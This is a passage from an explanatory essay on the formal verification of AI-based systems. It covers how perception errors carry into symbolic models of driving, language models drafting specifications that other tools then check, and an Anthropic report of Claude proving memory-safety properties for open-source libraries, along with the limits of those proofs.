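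This makes the proof much easier and shows exactly where the trusted part begins, but it doesn't solve the perception problem. A pedestrian missing from the list has the same effect as a missed concept in the premise of a learned specification. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the symbolic model, and they want the list to include uncertain and unknown objects. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't measure how often such a system would work.

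They also allow language models to draft specifications, provided other tools check the drafts for correct syntax, consistency, and agreement with the system's requirements and observed behaviour. The first two checks are easy to automate but miss important mistakes. A draft with "2 metres" instead of "20 metres" would pass both, and only comparing it with the original requirement or with real driving would reveal the error.

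### Proofs are getting cheaper

For ordinary software, the work needed to write proofs can fall quickly once the specification is clear. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. Anthropic worked on the project with the company Theorem.

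Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but argued that modelling and specification would remain the bottleneck. Anthropic's results are consistent with that. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash from a memory error if they run in a single thread and the input stays below a set size. They do not show that the library calculates the right results. Somebody has to decide whether those limits are acceptable.

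Deciding what to prove is relatively easy for software, because programmers can define a memory error precisely and reuse the definition for many libraries. A definition of a snowy stop sign would also be reusable, but nobody has one. Proofs that are easier to produce could still remove a different source of error, bugs in network verifiers, if machines also wrote proofs about the verifiers' code.
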